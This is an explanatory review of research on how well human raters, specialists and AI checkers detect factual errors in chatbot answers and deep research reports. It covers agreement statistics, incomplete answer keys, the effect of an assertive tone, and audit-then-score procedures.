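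The physicians used a five-point scale to say whether they agreed that the answer or sentence was correct, was relevant to the question, and communicated risks. The researchers reduced this to three points (agree, neutral and disagree) and calculated agreement with Randolph's kappa, a variant of the chance-corrected measures described earlier:

| Criterion | Whole answers | Sentences | Sentence ratings combined into one verdict per answer |
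|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

To combine the ratings, the researchers failed an answer on correctness if any sentence was incorrect, but passed it on relevance or risks if at least one sentence qualified.

Bologna and colleagues conclude that splitting an answer into statements helps when raters can judge each statement by itself. Relevance depends on the surrounding text, so a sentence explaining what causes ringworm may be essential background in one answer and a digression in another. How well an answer communicates risks is hard to judge with either method, because raters have to think of warnings it should have included.

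The physicians were about equally confident rating whole answers and rating sentences, with averages of 3.37 and 3.40 on a five-point scale. In a survey afterwards, they reported that rating sentences took more mental effort, but that they felt slightly more successful and less frustrated doing it. One physician called the highlighted sentences "kind of tricky" because they still had to be put in context.

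The physicians also re-rated six answers at the end of the study. They repeated their own correctness verdicts 97% of the time for whole answers but only 86% for sentences. Agreement between physicians showed the opposite pattern and was higher for sentences, but six answers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### How near-perfect scores inflate agreement

Randolph's kappa assumes that raters who guess would use every category equally often. With *k* categories, chance agreement is always 1/*k*:

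Randolph's kappa = (observed agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

The physicians approved almost everything. Averaged over the three sources of answers, correctness scored 0.88 for whole answers and 0.97 for sentences. Two people who each approve 97% of sentences at random will agree about 94% of the time, so a chance agreement of 33%, which assumes that the three categories are equally likely, is far too low.

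It is possible to estimate what a stricter correction would do. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) gives the usual baseline for a yes-or-no verdict as p² + (1 − p)², where *p* is the share of positive verdicts from all raters together. Suppose the scores count "agree" as 1, "neutral" as 0.5 and "disagree" as 0. The result then depends on whether the less favorable verdicts were neutral or outright disagreement, so the table gives both extremes:

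| Correctness | Whole answers | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Raw agreement that this implies | 83% | 93% |
| Stricter kappa if all lower verdicts were "disagree" | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Stricter kappa if all lower verdicts were "neutral" | 0.53 | 0.46 |

In both cases, the advantage of sentence rating disappears. It would remain only if physicians' lower ratings were mostly neutral for sentences and mostly "disagree" for whole answers. The raw figures also imply that when at least one of two physicians gave a sentence less than full marks for correctness, both did so at most about a third of the time.

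The same effect may explain part of the contrast with relevance. Sentences averaged only 0.72 for relevance, so the physicians had more room to disagree.

Bologna and colleagues had a precedent for using Randolph's kappa. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) used it for physicians' ratings of 140 answers because the physicians rarely marked some kinds of fault. Kappa was above 0.8 on 10 of 12 questions about the answers. But the choice of statistic can change the conclusion. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) describes agreement on ratings of health answers as generally modest by Randolph's kappa but generally poor by Krippendorff's alpha.

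Adding a category also raises Randolph's kappa, even if nobody uses it, because it lowers the assumed chance agreement. With raw agreement of 93.3%, kappa is 0.87 for two categories and 0.90 for three. *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites earlier advice against using the two-rater form of the statistic with three or more categories.

Stricter measures also have critics. *Multi-Label Agreement* points out that nobody observes chance agreement directly, so it always has to be estimated from a model of how raters behave. It adds that kappa-like measures can be small when nearly all verdicts are the same, even if raters agree on most items. A value near zero would therefore mean that the physicians' ratings contain little evidence of agreement about which sentences are wrong, which is what checking is meant to find. It would not prove that the physicians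 judged badly.

Cecil and Freedman used alpha to measure agreement for both methods. It was 0.16 when raters scored whole medical answers and 0.15 when they scored sections, so scoring by section did not raise agreement. (Randolph's formula would give a much higher value for sections, 0.70, based on their 85% raw agreement.) Each section was the text between line breaks, which can contain several claims, so smaller units might have helped more.

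### Why physicians' answers scored higher sentence by sentence

The two designs gave different pictures of who writes the most accurate answers:

| Source of the answer | Average length (tokens) | Correctness, whole answers | Correctness, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 106 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 124 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 | 170 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Physicians' answers came last by a wide margin when raters judged whole answers, but narrowly first when they judged individual sentences. GPT-4 and Llama looked equally good in the whole-answer ratings but differed in the sentence ratings.

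Bologna and colleagues suspect that holistic raters mistook length and elaboration for accuracy. The physicians' answers were shorter and more direct, and someone reading a whole answer may rate a longer, more detailed one higher even when asked only about correctness. A rater who sees one highlighted sentence has less opportunity to do this.

Liu and colleagues found stronger evidence of such a bias in news summaries. They had workers score some summaries without seeing the article, which measures only how much people like the text. Across 12 systems, these scores correlated at 0.93 with the scores workers gave when they could compare the summary with the article. The scores given with the article also correlated at 0.88 with summary length.

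In a smaller analysis of four workers, a worker's own score without the article predicted their score with it better than other workers' scores did (correlations of 0.40 and 0.19). In a test of four models, workers gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the highest scores both with and without the article. But it scored lowest when they compared whole summaries with the reference, and it covered the fewest content units. The experiment makes it more plausible that length biases judgments of accuracy, but does not prove it, because these workers were judging whether a summary contained the important information.

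However, length alone probably doesn't explain the physicians' low scores. GPT-4's answers averaged only 18 tokens longer than the physicians' and 46 tokens shorter than Llama's, yet holistic raters scored GPT-4 and Llama almost identically. If the raters were biased, they probably favored the models' style or thoroughness more than the length of their answers.

Another possibility is that holistic raters noticed real faults that sentence raters could not record. A physician who thinks an answer omits something essential can give the whole answer a lower score, but has no sentence to mark down. Omissions should not affect correctness as the researchers defined it, but raters may have counted them anyway. Bologna and colleagues also acknowledge that sentence ratings may miss errors between sentences, for example in dosages.

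Averaging over sentences can also make errors look less serious, since an answer with one wrong sentence in six still scores 0.83. This effect is too small to explain the gap, because if 1% of sentences were wrong, at most about 6% of six-sentence answers would contain an error.

The physicians' answers came from a collection curated by a team of doctors, which is some reason to believe the 0.99. But Bologna and colleagues had no independent answer key, so they could not tell whether the sentence raters were fairer or had missed something. The sentence raters agreed more by the study's measure but found fewer faults in these answers, so their higher agreement isn't evidence that they caught more errors.

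### Agreement compared with an answer key

Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) built an answer key in *STORYSUMM*. They collected 96 language-model summaries, each about a paragraph long, of short stories from Reddit, and had people look for details that misrepresented the story.

Freelancers hired through Upwork judged summaries both as wholes and sentence by sentence. Four judged whole summaries, and a summary passed if at least three considered it faithful. Three freelancers also judged sentences and explained each error they found, and a summary failed if two of them flagged the same sentence. Judging sentences showed where the errors were, but the pass rates were almost identical, at 64% for whole summaries and 63.5% sentence by sentence.

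The choice of raters made a much bigger difference. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who also judged whole summaries, passed 97% of them. When three of the researchers did the same and discussed their disagreements, they passed 55%.

The researchers also tried giving freelancers a list of possible errors from GPT-4 before they judged each whole summary. They then merged the errors from three methods into one answer key, after removing false ones that had come from GPT-4's suggestions. According to this key, 60 of the 96 summaries contained an error:

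| Method | Agreement (kappa) | Faulty summaries found, of 60 | Good summaries rejected, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 0.85 | 35 | 0 |
| Researchers, whole summaries | 0.27 | 43 | 0 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions, whole summaries | 0.23 | 50 | 15 |

The method with by far the highest agreement found the fewest faulty summaries. This standard kappa accounts for how often raters use each label, so near-perfect scores do not explain the 0.85. The researchers' 0.27 measures agreement before they discussed their verdicts, but they settled on the 43 faulty summaries afterwards.

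The table does not isolate the effect of splitting, because the methods also differed in who did the rating and what help they had. The last column contains zeros because the researchers included in the key every error that they or the sentence raters had reported. The key may also be incomplete, since it would not include an error that all three methods missed.

Many of the missed errors involved small details or distortions of meaning. In one story, a woman propositions a man who turns her down, and his husband then insults her. The summary attributes both the rejection and the insult to the same man. Only the freelancers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions caught this. Each half of the summary's sentence is close to an event in the story, so raters can read it carefully and still wrongly agree that it is faithful.

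## How many errors raters miss

To count the errors that raters miss, researchers need a list of errors that doesn't depend on those raters alone. Subbiah and colleagues made one for 96 story summaries by merging the findings of several groups. Cecil and Freedman did so on a larger scale for chatbots' medical answers. They had people and a language model look for errors, then hired medical experts and fact-checkers to decide which reported errors were real.

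### The MDHJudgments study

Their collection, MDHJudgments, contains 541 answers from three chatbots to questions that a patient or parent might ask about cystic fibrosis or children's infectious diseases. Of these answers, 140 came from a prompt meant to make the chatbot insert a factual error, so the collection can't show how often chatbots normally get medical facts wrong. The study had three stages:

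1. First-pass raters judged each answer as a whole on a three-point scale. They then went through the same answer section by section, where a section is the text between two line breaks, and marked any errors. The raters were eight medical experts, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers. Most answers had between two and eight raters.
2. GPT-5 read each section that contained a claim, together with the question and the surrounding text, and reported whether it saw a factual problem. Its prompt said that errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one.
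3. Adjudicators reviewed 834 sections. First-pass raters had disagreed about 402 of them, and only GPT-5 had reported an error in another 389. A further 35 came from answers that were supposed to contain an inserted error which nobody had found. In the last 8, raters had reported an error but GPT-5 had not.

At least one medical expert and at least one fact-checker reviewed each of the 834 sections. The medical experts, all general practitioners, first judged the section from their own knowledge, then read the comments that raters or GPT-5 had made about it and could change their verdict. The fact-checkers also read the comments, and had to find a relevant web page and copy the passage that best supported their decision.

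Medical experts found an error in 692 of the 834 sections, and fact-checkers found an error in 596. The medical experts' count is nearly a third of all the sections that contained claims.

Many of the errors are easy to miss. One answer told the parent of a teenager with greasy stools that Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis could be the cause. GPT-5 flagged the mention of ulcerative colitis, on the grounds that the disease affects only the colon and doesn't usually cause greasy stools. The medical expert had initially accepted the section, but called the mistake a major one after reading the objection.

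### What ratings of whole answers missed

Cecil and Freedman compared each answer's average holistic score with the share of its sections that contained an error. The correlation was −0.39. Answers with higher scores tended to have a smaller share of faulty sections, but the scores account for only about 15% of the variation in that share (0.39² ≈ 0.15).

Among answers with three or more sections, most that received the highest possible average score had at least one faulty section, and several had faults in more than half of their sections. When an answer had only one or two sections and each contained an error, the most common rating was "fully accurate".

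Some of this mismatch is not the raters' fault. The top score meant that the medically relevant claims were accurate, so a rater could notice a wrong phone number and still give the answer the top score. The raters also disagreed a lot about the scores, and random noise in scores pulls a correlation towards zero. But whatever the reason, a reader who assumes an answer with the top score has no errors will usually be wrong about the longer answers.

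The study gives no detection rate for holistic rating. Nobody can tell from a score of 2 out of 3 which error the rater saw, so the score can't be checked against a list of errors.

### What the same raters missed section by section

To check section verdicts, Cecil and Freedman built two answer keys, one with the medical experts' verdicts and one with the fact-checkers'. Where all the first-pass raters agreed and nobody adjudicated the section, both keys use the raters' shared verdict.

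| | Detection rate (medical experts' key) | Flags that were correct | Detection rate (fact-checkers' key) | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual first-pass rater | 21% | 87% | 20% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 90% | 80% | 90% |

The 21% comes from raters who decided whether each section contained an error, rather than rating the answer as a whole. They still missed about four errors in five, so judging smaller parts was not enough by itself for them to find most of the errors.

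This was not full claim checking, because a section could contain several claims and raters didn't have to look for evidence on each one. Students and AI researchers had to find at least one source per answer, while medical experts didn't have to find any.

Among the first-pass raters, medical experts had the lowest detection rate, at 12%, compared with 22% for students and 37% for AI researchers. The groups read different sections, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but the pattern fits the idea that looking things up matters more than medical training.

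The adjudication stage also suggests that lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem. The general practitioners at that stage also worked from memory. They reported an error in 65% of their initial judgments and in 85% after considering the comments, so at first they had spotted about three-quarters of the errors they eventually confirmed. Unlike the first-pass raters, they saw isolated excerpts, and the researchers had told them that some earlier reviewers had found an error in each one. The comparison is rough, because their own verdicts determined what counted as an error and they could change their first answers.

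GPT-5 had an advantage in the table because its flags helped decide which sections the adjudicators saw. To measure this advantage, Cecil and Freedman ran the same prompt nine more times with GPT-5 and nine times with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model that had played no part in choosing the sections. On the two keys, GPT-5's median detection rates were 67% and 74%, and Gemini's were 59% and 65%. Even Gemini's rates were about three times the raters' rate. The share of correct flags fell to between 81% and 83%, but this is probably an underestimate, because a new flag on an unadjudicated section counted as a false alarm.

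### Would more raters help?

If raters miss errors independently, the chance that at least one of *n* raters catches a given error is 1 − 0.79^n. That gives 38% for two raters, 51% for three and 76% for six, so it would take about six raters to catch as many errors as GPT-5.

Two raters seem to flag errors roughly independently of each other. If each has a 21% chance of flagging a faulty section, independently of the other, then both should flag about 12% of the faulty sections that at least one of them flags (0.21² / (1 − 0.79²)). The actual figure, for all sections, was 13%.

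But extra raters help only if a single flag is enough to trigger a review. Many studies take a majority vote instead, which discards any error that only one person noticed. If three independent raters each catch 21% of errors, a majority would catch only about 11% (3 × 0.21² × 0.79 + 0.21³), fewer than one rater alone.

### How far to trust the 21%

The adjudicators reviewed only sections where there was some sign of an error, so a section that the raters and GPT-5 all approved normally counted as correct. Any errors in those sections are missing from both keys, so the true detection rates for raters and for GPT-5 are probably lower than the measured ones.

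Other weaknesses make the raters look worse than they were. One is that the questionnaire told medical experts to assume the comments were correct when they reconsidered a section. Almost every section they had been unable to judge without more research was then counted as an error. Counting only the errors they reported before that step would remove about a quarter of the key, which could raise the raters' detection rate to 27% at most.

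The definition of an error also differed between stages. First-pass raters were told not to verify references, and their section verdicts weren't meant to cover missing information, but the medical experts could count a nonexistent publication as a minor error. Of the sections where the experts confirmed an error, 21% had a comment about a citation and 22% had a comment about missing information.

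If we dropped all of those sections and assumed that the raters caught none of the errors in them, their detection rate would still rise only to about 37%. That assumption is too generous, because the raters did report bad citations. Citations came up in 21% to 29% of their comments, depending on the group, but in only 16% of GPT-5's.

The adjudicators agreed only slightly more than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.05 for pairs of medical experts and about 0.15 for pairs of fact-checkers. A medical expert and a fact-checker judging the same section reached the same verdict 73% of the time.

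One dispute was over whether Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can leave teenagers with long-term fatigue. The fact-checker found no support for this and counted it as an error, but the medical expert accepted it.

Two raters can give a section the same verdict and still disagree about a claim in it. One section stated that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200% to 300% of the standard calorie intake. The fact-checker found a children's hospital document saying that many teenagers with the disease need 30% to 50% more calories than others. The medical expert thought that many children do need two or three times as much. Both marked the section as containing a major error, apparently because it also had other mistakes, such as presenting a product for diabetics as a cystic fibrosis formula. Separate verdicts on each claim would have shown that they disagreed about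 the calorie figure.

The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 21%. However, two groups of adjudicators using different methods both estimated the raters' rate at about 20%, and neither the comments nor the wider definition could raise it above 40% on its own.

### How an incomplete answer key misleads

Researchers usually test an automated checker against labels from people, so errors that people miss can make a good checker look bad. In an extreme case from MDHJudgments, first-pass raters agreed on 1,339 sections and reported an error in only six of them. GPT-5 flagged five of those six, but it also flagged so many other sections that only 2% of its flags matched the raters' labels. On the adjudicated keys, however, 90% of its flags were correct.

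The two figures cover different sets of sections, because the adjudicated keys include sections on which raters had disagreed. But corrected labels must explain much of the change. Of the 834 adjudicated sections, 389 were included only because GPT-5 alone had flagged them. Medical experts found errors in 692 of the 834. Even if those included all 445 of the other sections, the experts must have upheld at least 247 of the flags that GPT-5 alone had raised.

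Errors that raters miss can reverse a ranking of checkers, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 20 of 100 sections contain an error, and the answer key lists only the four that a rater caught. A perfect checker flags all 20, but 16 of those flags count as false alarms, so its measured precision is 20%. A checker that flags only the rater's four scores 100%, although it misses 16 errors.

Planted errors avoid this problem, since researchers know where each one is, but they may differ from the mistakes models make on their own.

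### Two re-checks of the same medical answers

Answer keys written by specialists have gaps too. Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues (2026), in *MedExpert*, published 540 chatbot answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, with errors marked by clinicians who specialize in those fields. Cecil and Freedman ran their GPT-5 prompt on this collection and gave medical experts 124 sections where the model and the clinicians disagreed:

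| Who had reported an error | Sections | Upheld by medical experts |
|---|---|---|
| Only GPT-5 | 65 | 51 (78%) |
| Only the clinicians | 59 | 32 (54%) |

Some of the 51 upheld flags concerned trivial points, such as whether doctors use stirrups during amniocentesis, a test in which they draw fluid from around the fetus. Others could matter to a patient, such as a claim about how much vaginal bleeding is normal afterwards. The original clinicians focused on errors that could cause clinical harm, so they may have seen some of the trivial ones and left them out. Cecil and Freedman therefore say their re-check is not an audit of MedExpert by its own standards.

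A second re-check found the opposite problem. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), five clinicians reviewed all 225 sentences that MedExpert listed as factually wrong and kept only 86 as errors. They removed the error label entirely from 63 and reduced it to a general comment for 39. For the other 37, they decided that the answer had left something out but had not stated anything false.

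Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators read comments alleging an error before deciding, and they mostly confirmed errors. The clinicians in the second re-check saw verdicts and reasoning from six language models. When Huang and colleagues later tested six models with their best search tool, the models flagged 8% to 35% of the 86 remaining errors. The clinicians had therefore probably seen mostly favorable verdicts, and they mostly cleared the sentences. Both groups' verdicts moved towards what they had been shown, and neither study can show whether this material helped them judge correctly or swayed them unduly.

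In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues used language models to pick out doubtful labels in four older collections, where people had judged whether a short text was consistent with its source. Two of the researchers then re-judged the disputed cases without seeing the original labels or the models' verdicts, so neither could influence them. They found that between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong, depending on the collection. Models scored up to 15% higher against the corrected labels. The true share of wrong labels may be greater, because the researchers didn't re-judge cases where the models agreed with the original label.

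Researchers also have to decide how to treat disputed errors. *JuICE* (2026), a test of whether models can spot cultural mistakes in chatbot answers, uses two language models to suggest errors that native speakers may have missed. It then keeps an error only if every human validator agrees. This rule excludes doubtful errors from the answer key, but it also marks a checker wrong for finding a real error on which people disagree.

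### How an assertive tone hides errors

Tone is one reason raters miss errors. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues tested this directly by varying the tone of answers from five models that are now obsolete. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 outputs. The table compares the share they marked as faulty with the share in the researchers' own sample of 300, leaving out refusals:

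| Tone | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Misstates the request: crowdworkers | Misstates the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers reported half as many factual errors in assertive text as in text written without a tone instruction, although the researchers found slightly more in the assertive text. The crowdworkers reported over half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious text, but less than a tenth as many in assertive text.

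The two groups did not mark exactly the same outputs, and nobody matched their individual flags, so these ratios are not detection rates. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs in each style, so their percentages are also imprecise. The three figures for factual errors correspond to roughly 6, 12 and 14 faulty outputs. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter, which may be why they contained fewer errors.

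The last two columns cover outputs that misrepresented information in the request, such as a summary that changed a detail of the news article. Crowdworkers missed most of these errors, even though they had the request in front of them and didn't need to look anything up. So failing to search for evidence can't be the only reason raters miss errors.

Lack of time probably contributed. The crowdworkers received £0.60 per pair of outputs, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking both outputs for seven kinds of error. The researchers also used the most common verdict among several crowdworkers, so an error that only one person noticed would usually go unrecorded.

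A bad general impression can also make raters report errors that aren't there. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some outputs paired with the wrong request. The crowdworkers correctly marked these outputs as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that controlled the wording more tightly. The researchers showed 800 people one item each: an image, a description of a moral situation, and a model's explanation of whether the behavior was acceptable. They planted errors in most of the explanations and varied the tone without changing the content, by replacing words such as "might" and "possibly" with "definitely" and "clearly".

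Participants noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omitted steps. They also reported an error in about 16% of the explanations that had none. Compared with a neutral tone, a confident tone reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39% (a coefficient of −0.49), which would lower a detection rate of 60% to about 48%. Participants' trust in the model and their agreement with its conclusion hardly changed.

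This supports the 2023 result, with two reservations. The texts were moral reasoning, not factual answers. The estimate also includes the explanations without errors, so a confident tone may make people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, not just worse at spotting real ones. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) studies confident wording in several languages, but measures whether people rely on an answer, not whether they find its mistakes.

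Splitting an answer into plainly worded claims would remove much of its assertive tone before raters judge the facts. That might help them notice more errors, but none of these experiments tested whether it does.

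## Expert raters checking claims in expert-level reports

Some AI systems now write *deep research reports*, which are long, cited reports based on searches of many sources. These can be as technical as the papers they draw on, so a checker may need to know the field to notice that a study measured something slightly different from what the report says. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) used hidden test claims to measure how often specialists' verdicts are correct.

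### The DeepFact study

In a pilot, the researchers found that one report could contain hundreds of checkable claims and that checking a hard one could take hours. Small mismatches in expertise also mattered. A specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning was often slower and less accurate on a report about models that look up documents before answering. Second annotators who knew a topic less well often deferred to the first annotator, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more correct.

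For the main study, the researchers therefore matched raters closely to reports. They recruited PhD students who had each published at least one peer-reviewed, first-author paper in the area. Professors in the pilot were often less familiar with the fine details. Each student wrote six research questions, three AI systems wrote reports on them, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports from five fields, including public health and control theory, so apparently only about five specialists took part.

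The researchers sampled about 40 claims per report, favoring those that were central to the report's argument or that an automated checker had flagged as doubtful. Each claim was a full sentence, which counted as unsupported if any detail in it was unsupported. The specialists earned about $30 an hour on average and knew that full pay depended on passing hidden tests, so carelessness probably doesn't explain their mistakes.

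### How the researchers planted errors

About a quarter of the items were hidden claims with known answers, 23 of them true and 120 with a planted error. The researchers chose narrow statements for the true claims, such as a single statistic, and confirmed that the cited source supported them. They made the false claims by altering real sentences from the reports, so they only had to establish that their change made the sentence wrong. That takes much less expertise than working out whether an arbitrary sentence is right.

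The planted errors imitate mistakes that AI systems had made in the pilot, at three stages of research:

| Stage | Original sentence | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting evidence | Credits one finding about antibiotic resistance in soil to Guo and another to Forsberg | Swaps the two names |
| Analysing it | About one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells | One per 300 |
| Generalising from it | Persistence was among the factors associated with language learners' listening scores | Persistence was the primary factor, and motivation and age had little influence |

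After the study, the researchers showed the specialists the hidden claims and how they had made them. The specialists agreed with 99.3% of the answers in the answer key, so mistakes in the key don't explain their scores.

### What a score of 60.8% means

Working alone, the specialists correctly judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims (60.8%). Marking every claim unsupported would have been correct 84% of the time.

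The specialists had no reason to use that strategy, because only 27% of the other claims they checked were unsupported. They made 56 mistakes, mostly by accepting planted errors, since at most 23 of the mistakes can be true claims that they rejected. They therefore accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors, which puts their detection rate between 53% and 73%. It is probably near the lower end, since a specialist who finds that a narrow claim's source supports it has little reason to reject the claim.

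This suggests that specialists tend to accept a claim that fits what they already know. A soil scientist may recognize both Guo and Forsberg as relevant papers, so the sentence with the names swapped looks familiar. To find the error, the scientist has to open the papers and compare them with the sentence. Huang and colleagues report that the specialists were highly confident in these verdicts, so their confidence did not help identify the errors.

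The 60.8% also depends on the mix of claims. A specialist who approves every true claim and catches 53% of errors would score 61% on the hidden claims, but 87% on a set in which only 27% of claims are unsupported. The detection rate is the same in both cases, so it is a better guide to the specialist's ability.

Even at 53%, the DeepFact specialists did much better than the first-pass raters of medical answers in Cecil and Freedman's study, who caught about 21% of errors. However, the specialists judged one sentence at a time and knew about the hidden tests. Their 53% is also a detection rate for planted errors, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of graded severity in scientific papers, and most AI reviewers caught more of the blatant ones than the subtle ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*,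 planted 100 errors in psychology papers and acknowledges that nobody knows how closely they resemble the errors in real papers.

### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues then tested a procedure called *audit-then-score*, in which the answer key can change:

1. Specialists label the claims alone, and their labels become the first version of the key.
2. An automated checker labels the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with the key, it submits its own verdict with evidence and reasoning.
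3. An auditor, in this case the specialist, compares the two sides and accepts the checker's verdict only if it has the better support.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the key, and the researchers score the checker against that version.

For example, suppose a specialist has accepted a claim that there is one resistance gene per 300 bacterial cells. The checker opens the cited study, finds about one per 1,000, and disputes the label. The specialist then only has to compare the two figures, which is much easier than looking for a mistake that may not exist.

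The specialists went through three such rounds. They did not know how good each checker was, and the researchers had told them that both the checkers' verdicts and their own contained mistakes.

| Round | Automated checker | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists alone | None | 60.8% |
| First audit | SmolAgents, a general search system, with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
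| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

It took the specialists until the second audit to do better than marking every claim unsupported. The gain from the second audit to the third is fairly certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 7.9 points. This interval allows for differences between reports, but it can't show whether other specialists would do equally well.

In a simulation based on the same verdicts, most of the benefit remained when specialists audited a random half of the disputes in each round. Accuracy after three rounds was still 85.3%.

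### Where the improvement came from

The specialists, the checkers and repeated exposure to the same claims could all have contributed to the gain. Huang and colleagues show how verdicts on the hidden claims changed, and the totals match the first audit:

| Specialist at first | Checker | Specialist after the audit | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
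| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

The checker corrected the specialist on 22.4% of the claims and misled them on 2.8%. On another 13.3%, the specialist rejected the checker's wrong verdict. When the two disagreed, the specialist ended up with the right answer 81% of the time.

The checker alone was right on 72.7% of the claims. If the specialists had adopted all its verdicts, their accuracy would have risen by 11.9 points. It actually rose by 19.6 points, because they correctly overruled the checker on 13.3% of claims and wrongly overruled it on only 5.6%. By this calculation, the checker accounted for about three-fifths of the first round's gain and the specialists' judgment for the rest.

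A weakness of the procedure is that it did not correct any wrong labels that the checker agreed with, since the checker had no reason to dispute them.

The comments shown to Cecil and Freedman's medical adjudicators also changed many verdicts, but nobody could tell whether the changes were improvements. In DeepFact, the hidden answers show that most changes were improvements, at least for planted errors and narrow true claims.

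The later rounds are harder to interpret because the checkers got better while the specialists were seeing the same claims again. The study had no comparison group that rechecked its own labels without a checker's help, and practice alone can make a difference. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online workers fact-check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Without AI help, their accuracy was 75.1% in the first wave and 82.7% in a later wave that used the same sentences and drew on the same pool of people. These workers were not specialists and the text was less technical, so we can't simply subtract 7.6 points from DeepFact's gain.

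Jain and colleagues also tested which kinds of help made workers more accurate. On the 280 sentences where their checker was least sure of its verdict, seeing only its search results and selected quotations raised workers' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Workers who also saw its reasoning and verdict did better when the checker was right, but worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. In the later wave, evidence alone no longer helped, and showing the checker's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy.

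DeepFact's specialists saw verdicts and reasoning, which is the riskier kind of help. Still, the first checker misled them on only 4 of the 23 claims that they had judged correctly and it had judged incorrectly. Their expertise may have protected them, and so may giving their own verdict first. Earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues found that this can reduce over-reliance on AI advice.

Another possibility is that the specialists became more suspicious. Because 84% of the hidden claims were false, rejecting more claims would raise their overall accuracy even if they were no better at telling true claims from false ones. A separate score for the 23 true claims would show whether the specialists had started rejecting those too.

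At least some of the benefit remains without a human auditor. Huang and colleagues also had the checkers audit each other, each comparing its own verdicts and evidence with another's. In every pairing, the result was more accurate than the audited checker alone. Comparing two independent searches therefore seems to help whether a person or another checker does it, although both searches can still miss the same evidence.

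### Experts judging answers to their own questions

Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) had earlier used experts on a much larger scale in *ExpertQA*. They recruited 484 people from 32 fields, requiring formal education in the field and at least three years of work experience. These experts wrote questions and then rated sentences in the answers on a five-point scale from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect". The answers came from Bing Chat and several systems built on GPT-4.

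The experts had instructions to spend no more than two or three minutes verifying each claim. They spent an average of 13.8 minutes on each answer, which contained about six sentences, so they had less than two and a half minutes per sentence. In that time, they also had to judge the sentence's citations and relevance and correct any mistakes. They rated just over half of the claims "definitely correct", and Malaviya and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to be more confident in such a short time.

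Only one expert judged each claim. To test the labels, the researchers rechecked answers to 60 questions in each of two fields they knew, and agreed with the experts more than 85% of the time on most kinds of label. This measured agreement, and a later recheck was much less favorable.

Huang and colleagues ran their checker on 200 ExpertQA sentences, half of them labeled "definitely correct" and half "definitely incorrect". Its verdicts differed from the labels on 90 sentences. Fourteen of those contained nothing to verify, such as a suggestion that the user narrow down the question. Experts then judged 30 of the other 76 without seeing the label or the checker's verdict, and agreed with the checker's verdict on 28. For example, a sentence saying that an in-memory database keeps everything in memory and saves nothing to disk was labeled "definitely correct", but many such databases do save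 data to disk.

This result is strong evidence that a single expert's label, even a confident one, can't safely be treated as the correct answer. It doesn't show that ExpertQA's labels are wrong that often overall, because the recheck covered only labels that the checker disputed, and the sample contained equal numbers of both labels regardless of how common they are. The new experts could also use language models, which might make the same mistakes as the checker.

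### When experts disagree about how strict to be

Experts can also disagree when nobody has overlooked anything. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had specialists with fact-checking experience check about 300 claims from AI systems' answers about politics and current events. At least two people judged each claim, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.39, compared with 0.47 on an earlier set of about 200 claims.

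If the experts flagged about a fifth of the claims, the share that was unsupported in this test, an alpha of 0.39 corresponds to raw agreement of about 80%. Two experts would both have flagged only about a third of the claims that at least one of them flagged.

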